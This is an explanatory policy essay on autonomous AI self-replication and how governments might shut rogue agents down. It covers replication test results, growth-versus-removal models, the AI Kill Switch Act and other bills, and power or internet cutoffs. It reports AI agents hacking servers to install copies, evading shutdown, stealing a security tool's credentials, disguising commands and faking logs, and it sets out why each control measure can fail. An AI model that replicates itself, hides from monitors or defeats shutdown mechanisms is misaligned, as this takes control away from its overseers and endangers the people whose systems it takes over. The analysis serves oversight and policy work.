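In November 2024, METR published a threat model of "rogue replication". Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that it treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. They add that until recently, even the leading models could not complete every step of replication.

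In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a test that divides replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on new hardware, and staying there. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families. That score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, and an escaped agent might not get ten attempts. RepliBench also tested each skill separately, so it did not show whether a model could combine them.

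AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success rates on its replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, but found no evidence yet of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI still thought models would probably fail in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers.

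In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, METR again concluded that further incremental development was unlikely to create a rogue replication risk if trends held. AI companies had meanwhile given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously, but no longer lists this as a trigger. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that does not delay a release.

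### Complete copies in 2026

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research were the first to report agents completing the whole sequence: breaking into a server, copying a model's weights and a harness onto it, and getting the new copy to answer a request. The table leaves out runs where the model refused to take part.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) |
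| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead. Anthropic or OpenAI could have cut off the agent doing the break-in, but not the Qwen model it installed.

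Refusals reduced the totals considerably. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, so only 7 percent of its runs produced a working copy. Refusals are weak protection, though, because they were inconsistent and people can remove an open-weight model's safety training.

A copy also has to be able to make further copies. In one demonstration, after a single prompt, the smaller Qwen model spread to three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The four machines were on three continents. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, 9 percent of second-generation attempts and 6 percent of third-generation attempts succeeded.

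Even a 6 percent success rate could allow rapid growth if targets were plentiful. If each attempt took an hour, an agent would need about 16 hours on average to make one copy. But the testers gave the agents the address of a server with one easy flaw, no defensive software, and login details stored where real sites rarely keep them. The server also needed a powerful enough GPU, which few machines reachable from the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with GPUs is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

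Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, succeeded against a harder target. In a controlled test by the research group Epoch AI, it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The test did not involve replication, and most Firefox users do not have a data-center GPU, but the result suggests that self-replicating agents will not need easy flaws for long. The most capable models have also improved since Air and colleagues ran their tests, and by November Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on Epoch's capability index.

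### Replication on cheap devices

A smaller model could spread to more machines. In the Anthropic study *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether models could spread across household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

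Anthropic also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives the model's speed as 0.39 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of one. At that speed, writing 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes, and an agent that needed 100,000 tokens to copy itself would take about three days.

Anthropic tested whether models could spread across eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials, while the smaller models could not complete the sequence. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, small models' success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much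 as 84 percent. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Anthropic's software had started the agents and told them to spread, and the target devices required no password. This is a fair criticism of the headline result, and Anthropic itself calls the results an upper bound. But many cheap devices are insecure, and a person who wanted to release such a program would also start it and tell it to spread.

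An agent acting on its own would need a reason to copy itself. Robert Wiblin, discussing a later METR report, suggests that the reason could be to get more computing power, which helps models solve problems, as developers train them to do by whatever means they can find. The agents in OpenAI's July incident took over machines for much the same reason, though their aim was to pass a test.

### The race between copying and removal

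A simple model shows what defenders would have to achieve. Suppose that each copy founds another every F days on average and that defenders remove a copy after L days on average. The population then changes at a daily rate of

growth rate = 1/F − 1/L

The population doubles every 0.693 ÷ rate days if the rate is positive, and halves in that time, ignoring the minus sign, if the rate is negative. The table assumes that each copy creates another every 10 days, the population starts at 1,000 and there are always enough machines. All the numbers are illustrative.

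| Average time to removal | What the population does | Copies after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Halves in about 7 days | Probably none |
| 7 days | Halves in about 16 days | 21 |
| 10 days | Stays level | 1,000 |
| 14 days | Doubles in about 24 days | 13,000 |
| 30 days | Doubles in about 10 days | 403,000 |

Going from 14 days to 7 changes the outcome, but going from 30 days to 14 only slows the growth, so defenders could improve a great deal and still not stop it.

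Nobody has measured F or L for a replicating agent on real networks. The chain of copies made by the smaller Qwen model suggests that F would be under an hour if a target were always available. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days before any removals, defenders would have to remove copies in less than 4.3 days on average. Even scam sites that someone had already reported took a median of about two to six days to go offline, depending on the type.

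Median lifetimes are also misleading here, because a few long-lived copies can sustain the population. Suppose defenders remove 90 percent of copies after two days, but the other 10 percent last 100 days. The median lifetime is two days, but the average is (0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 100) = 11.8 days, so the population still grows if F is 10 days. Finding the hidden copies would then slow growth more than removing the obvious ones faster.

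A single large takedown reduces the number of copies only temporarily. If copies are removed after 14 days, a population that lost 90 percent of its copies in one day would recover in about 81 days. TrickBot also recovered from a takedown of this kind, although its human operators rebuilt it.

Acting early is much more effective, because small populations can die out by chance. If copying and removal happen at random, at the 10-day and 14-day rates respectively, a single copy's line has a 71 percent (10/14) chance of eventually dying out. For ten independent copies, the chance that all their lines die out is about 3 percent.

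### When more copies make copying easier

The simple model treats every copy as working alone. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, consider what happens if copies work together on breaking into new machines. In their model, the growth of the population per copy in each round is

growth per copy = κ × p(N) − μ

Here p(N) is the chance that N copies working together succeed, κ is the number of new copies per existing one after a success, and μ is the share of copies lost. Because p rises with N, the same agents may die out in a small group but multiply in a large one, which ecologists call an Allee effect.

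In one example, 16 agents have a 10 percent chance of success and need 20 percent to replace their losses. Each doubling of the group removes only about 2.4 percent of the remaining chance of failure, but the population still begins to grow once it passes about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see them decline and might wrongly conclude that a larger group was safe.

This is a toy model, and Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that it predicts where a real threshold would be. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but that its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of no more than 16. If such thresholds exist, defenders could push a population below the threshold and let ordinary losses eliminate the remaining copies. Cutting the copies' communications might have the same effect, since copies that can't share discoveries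 have to succeed alone.

Crawley and Tanaka also count only active systems that can help create more. A file of weights on a disk doesn't count as a copy, but defenders still have to find it because someone could start it later.

### Are the weights too large to move?

Model weights are large files, which is one reason to doubt that agents could spread quickly. The table shows how long they take to send at two steady connection speeds. The first, third and fourth sizes assume four bits per parameter, and the second is the size of the files in the Palisade tests.

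| Model | Size | 100 megabits a second | 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 15 GB | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Larger Qwen model | 119 GB | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters | 500 GB | 11 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 5 trillion parameters | 2,500 GB | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |

Size therefore hardly slows the copying of a small model, and even the largest models would take only days to copy. The hardware needed to run a large model is a much bigger obstacle. Nolan reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters and that models this large have to run in data centers, where developers can more easily monitor them and shut them down.

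Copies may also be easy to notice. Air and colleagues list large file transfers and unusual GPU use among the signs defenders could look for. These would stand out at a dentist's office but not at an AI company, which moves large models and runs GPUs all day. An AI company is also more likely to have the hardware the agent needs.

### Can the agent afford to spread?

Computing costs limit an agent that has to pay for its own hosting. In May 2026, Air and colleagues put the price of renting hardware at $1 to $2 an hour for the smaller Qwen model and $5 to $8 for the larger one. If each copy of the smaller model made a new copy every 10 days, it would have to earn $240 to $480 in that time to cover its own rent. A thousand of these copies would need $24,000 to $48,000 a day. An agent can probably buy hosting itself. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes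 software agents that do this, tested on a replica of a server marketplace. The agents on decentralized compute show that earning the money is harder.

This objection does not apply to stolen computing power, which the machine's owner pays for. An agent that breaks into machines is limited instead by the number of vulnerable ones. Failed attempts do little to set it back. In tests on an isolated virtual network, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) found that individual attacks often failed, but surviving copies could keep trying difficult targets until an attack succeeded.

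### Would defenders' AI even the odds?

Defenders can also use AI to detect and locate an agent faster, as Hugging Face did in July. That intrusion still probably lasted about two and a half days. A response that fast would outpace a replicator with an F of 10 days, but not one that made a copy every day.

AI may help attackers more in the period after a security fix is released but before users install it. In the Firefox test, GLM 5.3 worked out its attacks from fixes that had not yet reached users. A company that uses AI to find and fix flaws faster therefore also needs to deliver the fixes faster, or attackers may use them to find the flaws before users are protected.

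Household devices are the hardest case, because often nobody is responsible for watching or updating them. Anthropic advises making systems harder to infect, but also preparing for a world where replicators "are here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). The Conficker worm was still on nearly a million computers after six years, which suggests that replicators could also persist for years.

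## Laws that would let governments order a shutdown

A company that could stop an agent may not want to, or may not act in time. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the government order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. The bill would work best against agents that depend on a large company's model and would hardly affect agents that run on downloaded weights.

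The US government has already caused one shutdown without such a law. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may provide to foreigners, to issue the June 12 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over the most advanced models but no coherent rules for when to use it.

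### Which companies the Act covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, sets two main tests. Developing the AI system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, for example through an API or a hosted service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including revenue of affiliated companies.

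The Act applies to whoever operates the system or builds it into another one, so it could cover a cloud company that sells access to a model somebody else developed.

The revenue test may leave a gap for new models. A model released in January has no revenue from the previous year, and it is unclear from the text whether each model counts separately. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could settle this when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the Act becoming law and every year after. Systems offered only for personal, academic or noncommercial use would be exempt.

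### What a covered company would have to be able to do

DHS would also have 90 days to write rules requiring companies to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down entirely. Suspending one account is the most useful of these against a single agent, because other customers keep their service.

The text does not require companies to test the switch or keep it out of the AI system's reach. The second omission could matter because OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert about them. DHS could add both requirements in its rules. It would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns within 180 days.

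In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu's office promises a graduated response, from slowing a system down to shutting it off. But the bill only requires DHS to consider making companies prepare such steps, which include disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. Any emergency order would still have to be proportionate to the incident.

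### What would trigger an order

DHS could issue an order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Act lists four kinds:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
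- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the items on deaths and economic damage set a minimum amount of harm. Read literally, the last item could cover Summer Yue's agent, which kept deleting her email after she told it to stop, if its model came from a covered company. Shutting down a model over one inbox would be disproportionate, but the company might still have to report the incident. DHS could receive so many minor reports that it overlooks a serious one.

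However, incidents during structured testing do not count. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they escaped, but an unreleased model still has no customers or revenue. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), models from Anthropic and Meta have also hacked other companies during cybersecurity testing. The same exclusion could apply to those incidents.

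Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both the OpenAI incident and the June order against Anthropic. As written, the bill would probably not have authorized an order in either case. The office attributes the June order to the models' advanced hacking abilities, but a dangerous ability alone is not a covered incident under the bill. Congress could fix much of the problem in the OpenAI case by covering unreleased models and any test that affects outside systems.

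### From the first report to the appeal

The table gives the main steps and the time the Act allows for each.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Report a covered incident | Company | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Order a shutdown or a lesser measure | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | No limit |
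| Save the weights and activity records, notify users, and confirm that it has carried out the order | Company | "As soon as practicable" |
| Check that the company complied | DHS | No limit |
| Ask DHS to reconsider | Company | 48 hours after the order |
| Answer that request | DHS | 5 days, after which silence counts as a refusal |
| Ask a federal appeals court to review the order | Company | 60 days after the order |

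The Act's 15-day reporting period is long. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on July 20. If the Act had applied and the period had started that day, the report would have been due on August 4, six days after OpenAI shut down the last known copy of a related model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI transparency, also gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. DHS could issue an order before the company reported only if it learned of the incident another way.

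The Act is stronger on verification. DHS would have to check compliance through an audit, activity records, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, and could not rely on the company's confirmation alone. OpenAI's staff reported on July 23 that all the relevant workloads were off, but on July 29 they found another running copy, which an outside audit might have found sooner.

A company that broke the rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions. For a company that earned $500 million a year from its AI system, the higher fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue from that system. For a company that earned $50 billion, it would be about 15 percent of that daily revenue. The largest companies could therefore afford to disobey for a while, although DHS could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

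Another provision could weaken the duty to have a working switch. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a shutdown failed because of a software fault, the company might have a month to repair it without penalty.

### Who would receive the order

A shutdown order can work only if the law covers a company that is able to stop the agent. Whether such a company exists depends largely on how the agent is hosted.

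| Where the agent runs and which model it uses | Who could receive an order | What might keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own cluster, with a model on sale | The developer | Anything the agent left on other companies' systems |
| Developer's own cluster, with an unreleased model | Probably nobody | The whole agent |
| Home computer, cloud machine or serverless function, calling a covered company's model | The model company | The harness, its timers and its scripts |
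| Home computer, cloud machine or serverless function, with downloaded weights | Probably nobody | The whole agent |
| Any machine, calling a model run by a foreign company | The foreign company, if covered | The whole agent, if the company refuses |
| Decentralized compute, calling a covered company's model | The model company | The harness and its wallet |
| Decentralized compute, with downloaded weights | Probably nobody | The whole agent |

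Even when an agent calls a covered company's model, someone has to identify the right account first, and the agent may be able to switch models. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, used several providers, so DHS might have needed to send an order to each, and some might have been too small for the Act to cover.

The Act would probably not let DHS order a cloud provider to suspend a customer's machine, because a provider that only rents out the machine does not obviously "operate" the model on it. The Act would therefore not cover the company best placed to stop an agent that runs downloaded weights in a rented account. Outsiders would still have to rely on abuse reports to get such an agent shut down.

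Lieu told CNBC that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, because people can download a model and change whatever they want. He did not rule out including them in an alert system later. The bill's limit concerns copies that other people run, so a large company that hosted an open-weight model for paying customers might well be covered for the copies on its own servers.

An agent could also move from a model the Act covers to one it does not. In Palisade Research's replication tests, Claude models broke into servers and installed an open-weight Qwen model. After a similar real attack, DHS could order Anthropic to cut off the Claude agent, but nobody could carry out an order to shut down the Qwen copies without knowing where they were hosted. Stopping those copies might require broader measures, such as cutting power.

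A covered company does not have to be American, and DHS could investigate abroad where the law allowed. But a foreign company with no staff or property in the United States could ignore a shutdown order. German prosecutors needed other countries' help to seize Emotet's servers, and DHS would probably need similar help with servers abroad. An American company's foreign data centers should be easier to shut down, because DHS could send the order to the company in the United States.

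### California's earlier bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Developers of open-weight models had objected that they could not switch off copies on other people's computers, so the final text limited the duty to training and to models, including modified versions, that the developer controlled.

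SB 1047 went further than the AI Kill Switch Act in one respect. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the computing resources a customer was using to train or run models, if the customer had rented enough computing power to train a covered model. For some rented machines, a second party would therefore have had to be able to shut them down. The requirement would not have covered an ordinary agent on one cheap server.

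Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold is open to the same objection. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, small enough to fit on a good home computer, has since copied itself across four machines in Palisade's tests.

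Newsom acted on AI again on September 18, 2026, with an executive order. A governor's executive order directs state agencies and generally cannot impose new duties on private companies, so it is much weaker than the federal bill. California would probably need another act of the legislature to create a lasting power to order shutdowns.

### Other bills in Congress

Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, apparently S. 5417, would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build a kill switch into it. Kennedy said the company, not the federal government, would decide when to use the switch, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

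This avoids giving officials a new power, but it does not help when the company misjudges the danger. OpenAI could have stopped its tests on June 27, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A government order could correct such a mistake only if officials knew about the incident and judged it better than the company did.

On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The bill could still go through the ordinary process, but Stanciuc (2026) had reported on September 15, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that senators expected none of their pending AI bills to move.

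*Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) reports that on September 24 Representative Tom Kean Jr., also a Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name as Kennedy's. The name suggests that it is a companion to the Senate bill. McEachran also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on September 15, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling agents. One of its supporters, Representative Josh Gottheimer, complained that nobody can see the agents on US networks or verify who built them. Standards could help with that, but they would not give anyone the power to order a shutdown.

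The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. At least ten more members, only one of them a Republican, had joined Lieu and Moran as sponsors by October 5, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise, a member will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Its prospects in the House may be better then, because Democrats will control the chamber and Lieu will hold their fourth-highest post.

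As introduced, another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors published a summary on November 19 under which states could instead keep stricter laws. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum, which would leave California more room to try again.

### Britain's position

The British government rejected a kill switch in September 2026. By November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was calling for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. That statement of principle does not give British officials a power like the one in Lieu's bill.

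Britain also has reason to worry about shutdowns ordered by other governments. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* notes that the June order cut Britain off from Anthropic's models without warning. Lieu's bill would require a company that received an order to notify users, including those abroad, where practicable. It would not require advance warning or give foreign governments a say.

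### Who decides, what goes off, and when

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off, and when using it would be justified. Lieu's bill does name a decision-maker, the Secretary of Homeland Security, whom the president can fire at will and who would not need a court's permission before acting.

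Some critics therefore fear political abuse, and the concern is reasonable. The definition of an incident is broad enough that an administration hostile to a company could probably find one. The order would stay in force during an appeal, the first appeal would go back to DHS, and the text sets no expiry date. But Charles (2026) exaggerates in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* by objecting that the government could shut down AI "on a whim", since the Secretary would have to identify an incident, keep the response proportionate and report to Congress.

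The sponsors' best answer is that the government already used such a power in June, under export law, with no special procedure. Lieu's office calls that use awkward and says the bill would provide a clear authority and process. However, the bill leaves the older power in place, so officials who found the new procedure inconvenient could still use export controls. A stronger safeguard would be to require a court to confirm each order within a few days, as the German bill on cyberattacks would for some emergency measures. The shutdown could still start immediately.

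The scope of a shutdown matters most to people who depend on the model. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. Under Lieu's bill they would not, because an ordinary hospital would not meet the revenue test. But the hospital could still lose the software if it relied on a model that DHS ordered shut down. Any company that has built its work around one provider faces the same risk. McEachran advises organizations to plan for a shutdown.

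The bill gives these users some protection. DHS would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote the rules, and could require companies to prepare a backup or an earlier version of the model. If the harm came from one customer, an order could suspend only that account. These measures would help only if companies had already prepared them. Otherwise, an order aimed at some users could cut off every user, as the June order did.

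The switch could also be dangerous. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* opens with an AI that attacks air traffic control and locks its human operators out of its servers. A switch that relied on those servers would then be useless. An intruder who gained control of a switch that could cut off every customer at once could also cause the disruption that the law was meant to prevent. Companies would need to protect the switch at least as well as the model.

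Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system poses a "credible risk" of catastrophe. Under the bill's text, however, a credible risk is enough only for the preparatory measures that DHS must consider, while an emergency order requires an incident that has already occurred. Waiting for an incident reduces the danger of a needless shutdown, but if a system showed no earlier sign of sabotage, concealment or loss of control, the government might be unable to act until the damage occurred.

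Lieu says the duty would not slow development, and compares it to crash testing for cars. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that developers who can shut down their agents will ship products faster because customers will trust them more. Beall's claim is hard to test. Complying would probably cost companies more than adding a simple off button. OpenAI's slow search for its last checkpoint suggests that a covered company would need an accurate list of its running copies before it could promise to turn them all off.

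## Cutting electricity, the internet or the chips

Every agent needs electricity and a processor, and nearly all need a network, so officials could in principle stop an agent by taking one of these away, even if no company would help them. But a power cut works only if someone knows which building the agent is in, and nobody can switch off the whole internet. The AI chips in use today also don't have a license that a government could refuse to renew. Each measure would affect many people who have nothing to do with the agent.

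### A ladder that ends at the power grid

In their October 2026 white paper for Brown University, Colgan and colleagues arrange the responses to an out-of-control AI system in six escalating steps. Cutting the power comes last because it is the most damaging and least precise.

| Rung | Measure | Who would carry it out | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the agent | Developer or deployer | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
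| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the building's computers | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force other companies to disconnect it from the network | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | Officials must reach many companies, and one missed connection may be enough |
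| 6 | Disconnect the building from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The first three shutdown steps have already failed in incidents or tests. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert in June 2026, and its agents later obtained access tokens that were valid for a year. In Palisade Research's replication tests, Claude models installed copies of a Qwen model that Anthropic could not have shut down.

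Officials would resort to cutting grid power only if the earlier measures failed. The developer might be unwilling or unable to act, or the agent might have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer. People might also fail to agree quickly enough that they had lost control. These failures would normally coincide only through very bad luck, but Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable agent could cause them all by deceiving or coercing the people in charge. No agent is known to have done this on such a scale, though OpenAI's agents disguised some of their commands in small ways in July.

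### An agent on leased hardware

To illustrate the problem, Colgan and colleagues describe a midsize company that licenses a closed model from a leading developer and trains it further for commercial hacking work. The company runs the agent on leased capacity in a colocation center, which houses many customers' computers. Its license limits what it may build and sell, but gives the developer no way to shut the agent down.

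Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the company's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list to revoke. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The company's monitoring detects none of this because the agent sends it false logs.

The example deliberately involves a moderately dangerous agent. Officials might disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilization, but here they would probably have to respect them. Colgan and colleagues consider a court order the realistic route if the companies involved refuse to act. They call cutting off grid power "at best a weak backstop".

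Some details of the example also make a power cut more likely to work, since officials can identify the agent's hardware and the agent apparently has no copies elsewhere. But the stolen credentials would still work after the power went off. Anyone who had them could use them, and each organization would have to replace its own.

Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that could not quickly re-establish themselves on other machines. They accept that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can do so faster than people can detect it and issue an order. The smaller Qwen model in Palisade's tests took about 54 minutes to make each copy, which is probably less time than a court would need to consider such an order.

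### Why a power cut might not stop the computers

Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons a shutdown order could fail, including backup power, difficulty finding the agent's hardware, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

Finding the hardware is hard partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The buildings that could run an agent are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those needed to train its model.

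Data centers have backup power to survive blackouts, which makes them harder to shut down by cutting their electricity. Batteries take over immediately, and diesel generators usually start soon afterward. Many sites store enough fuel for a day or more and can have more delivered. Backup power kept data centers running in the two events that Colgan and colleagues cite.

The US government already relies on these generators. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centers to use them to leave more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). In October, the government authorized a power distributor to direct large customers to backup power if needed (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Officials can therefore get data centers off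 the grid quickly, but the computers stay on under these measures. To stop an agent, someone would also have to shut down the generators.

The data center's operator is much better placed to cut the power. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, intended for fires, that cuts both the grid supply and the backup. But officials would consider disconnecting the data center from the grid mainly when the operator had refused to act or could not.

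Michael Vermeer of RAND considers a local cutoff technically easy, and the main obstacles seem to be legal. Heatmap's *Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the US grid make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for the possibility that computers in one building could endanger people thousands of miles away. Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals do not solve this problem because they focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

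A power cut is most useful against an agent running in one known building, such as a developer's own cluster or a colocation center. It is less useful against an agent on a large cloud service, because the customer may have machines at several sites. A serverless function on AWS can run in any of several data centers in a region, so the next run could start in another. On decentralized compute, an agent with money can lease a new machine. A laptop can keep running on its battery, and its owner can close the program more easily than a utility can cut power to the house.

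Cutting power to a whole data center to stop one server could do a lot of damage to other people. A server with eight H100 chips, enough to run a strong open-weight model, uses about 10 kilowatts, which is 0.01 percent of the power used by a 100-megawatt data center. The cut would also stop everything else in the building, which might include hospital records or bank payments. Investigators would lose anything that existed only in the machines' memory.

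Based on the same figure, one large home generator could power the server, so cutting grid power is a poor defense against an owner who wants the agent to keep running.

### Why nobody can switch off the whole internet

Vermeer has also studied agents that have already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice: shutting down the internet, setting off nuclear weapons high above the ground, and sending other AI systems after the agent. The paper assumes an imminent and catastrophic threat to humanity and the US government, a far more extreme case than the agent in the colocation center.

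Vermeer examines three ways to shut down the internet. One is to disrupt routing, which directs data between networks. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to neighboring networks which addresses it can reach. If all the largest networks withdrew these announcements at once, almost the entire internet would become unreachable.

The US government would need to control nearly all of those networks at once. There is no published list of them, and most are probably based outside the United States. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might automatically reverse it. A capable agent might also find routes through smaller networks.

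A newer security system for routing might offer fewer targets, because it depends on certificates tied to five regional registries. Anyone who controlled the right keys could make other networks reject a network's announcements. But few networks use the system. In an informal 2022 survey of participants in a routing-security program, only 15 percent had reviewed or tested an early version.

Vermeer considers domain names a more practical target. Computers find each other by numerical addresses, and the domain name system translates names into those numbers. Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which are all US allies. This might make it possible to act quickly.

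Even if all 12 organizations cooperated, they would have to shut down nearly 2,000 copies of the root servers around the world. Other servers store recent answers, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day. An agent could avoid the problem by keeping its own list of numerical addresses. Names mainly help people, who would find the internet almost unusable without them.

The third way is to disconnect the physical equipment, but Vermeer concludes that disconnecting the whole internet in time would be physically impossible. More than 1,500 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, are active worldwide. Undersea cables carry over 99 percent of traffic between continents, and more than 600 are active or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, because it is concentrated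 there. But large companies have private connections that bypass the exchanges, and satellites and links within countries would remain.

Because of this redundancy, officials would have to cut every path between two machines to separate them. Even one very slow connection can be enough for the agent. At one megabit a second, a 15-gigabyte model takes about 33 hours to send, but a short command still arrives almost immediately. A partial shutdown would therefore slow the copying of models much more than it would disrupt communication between existing copies.

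An internet shutdown would mainly stop agents that call a remote model, as would cutting off a single computer. An agent with its own model, or one running in its developer's cluster, could keep working and even spread within the local network. Vermeer stresses that a shutdown would contain an agent without removing it, so people would still have to find and delete every copy without using the internet to coordinate.

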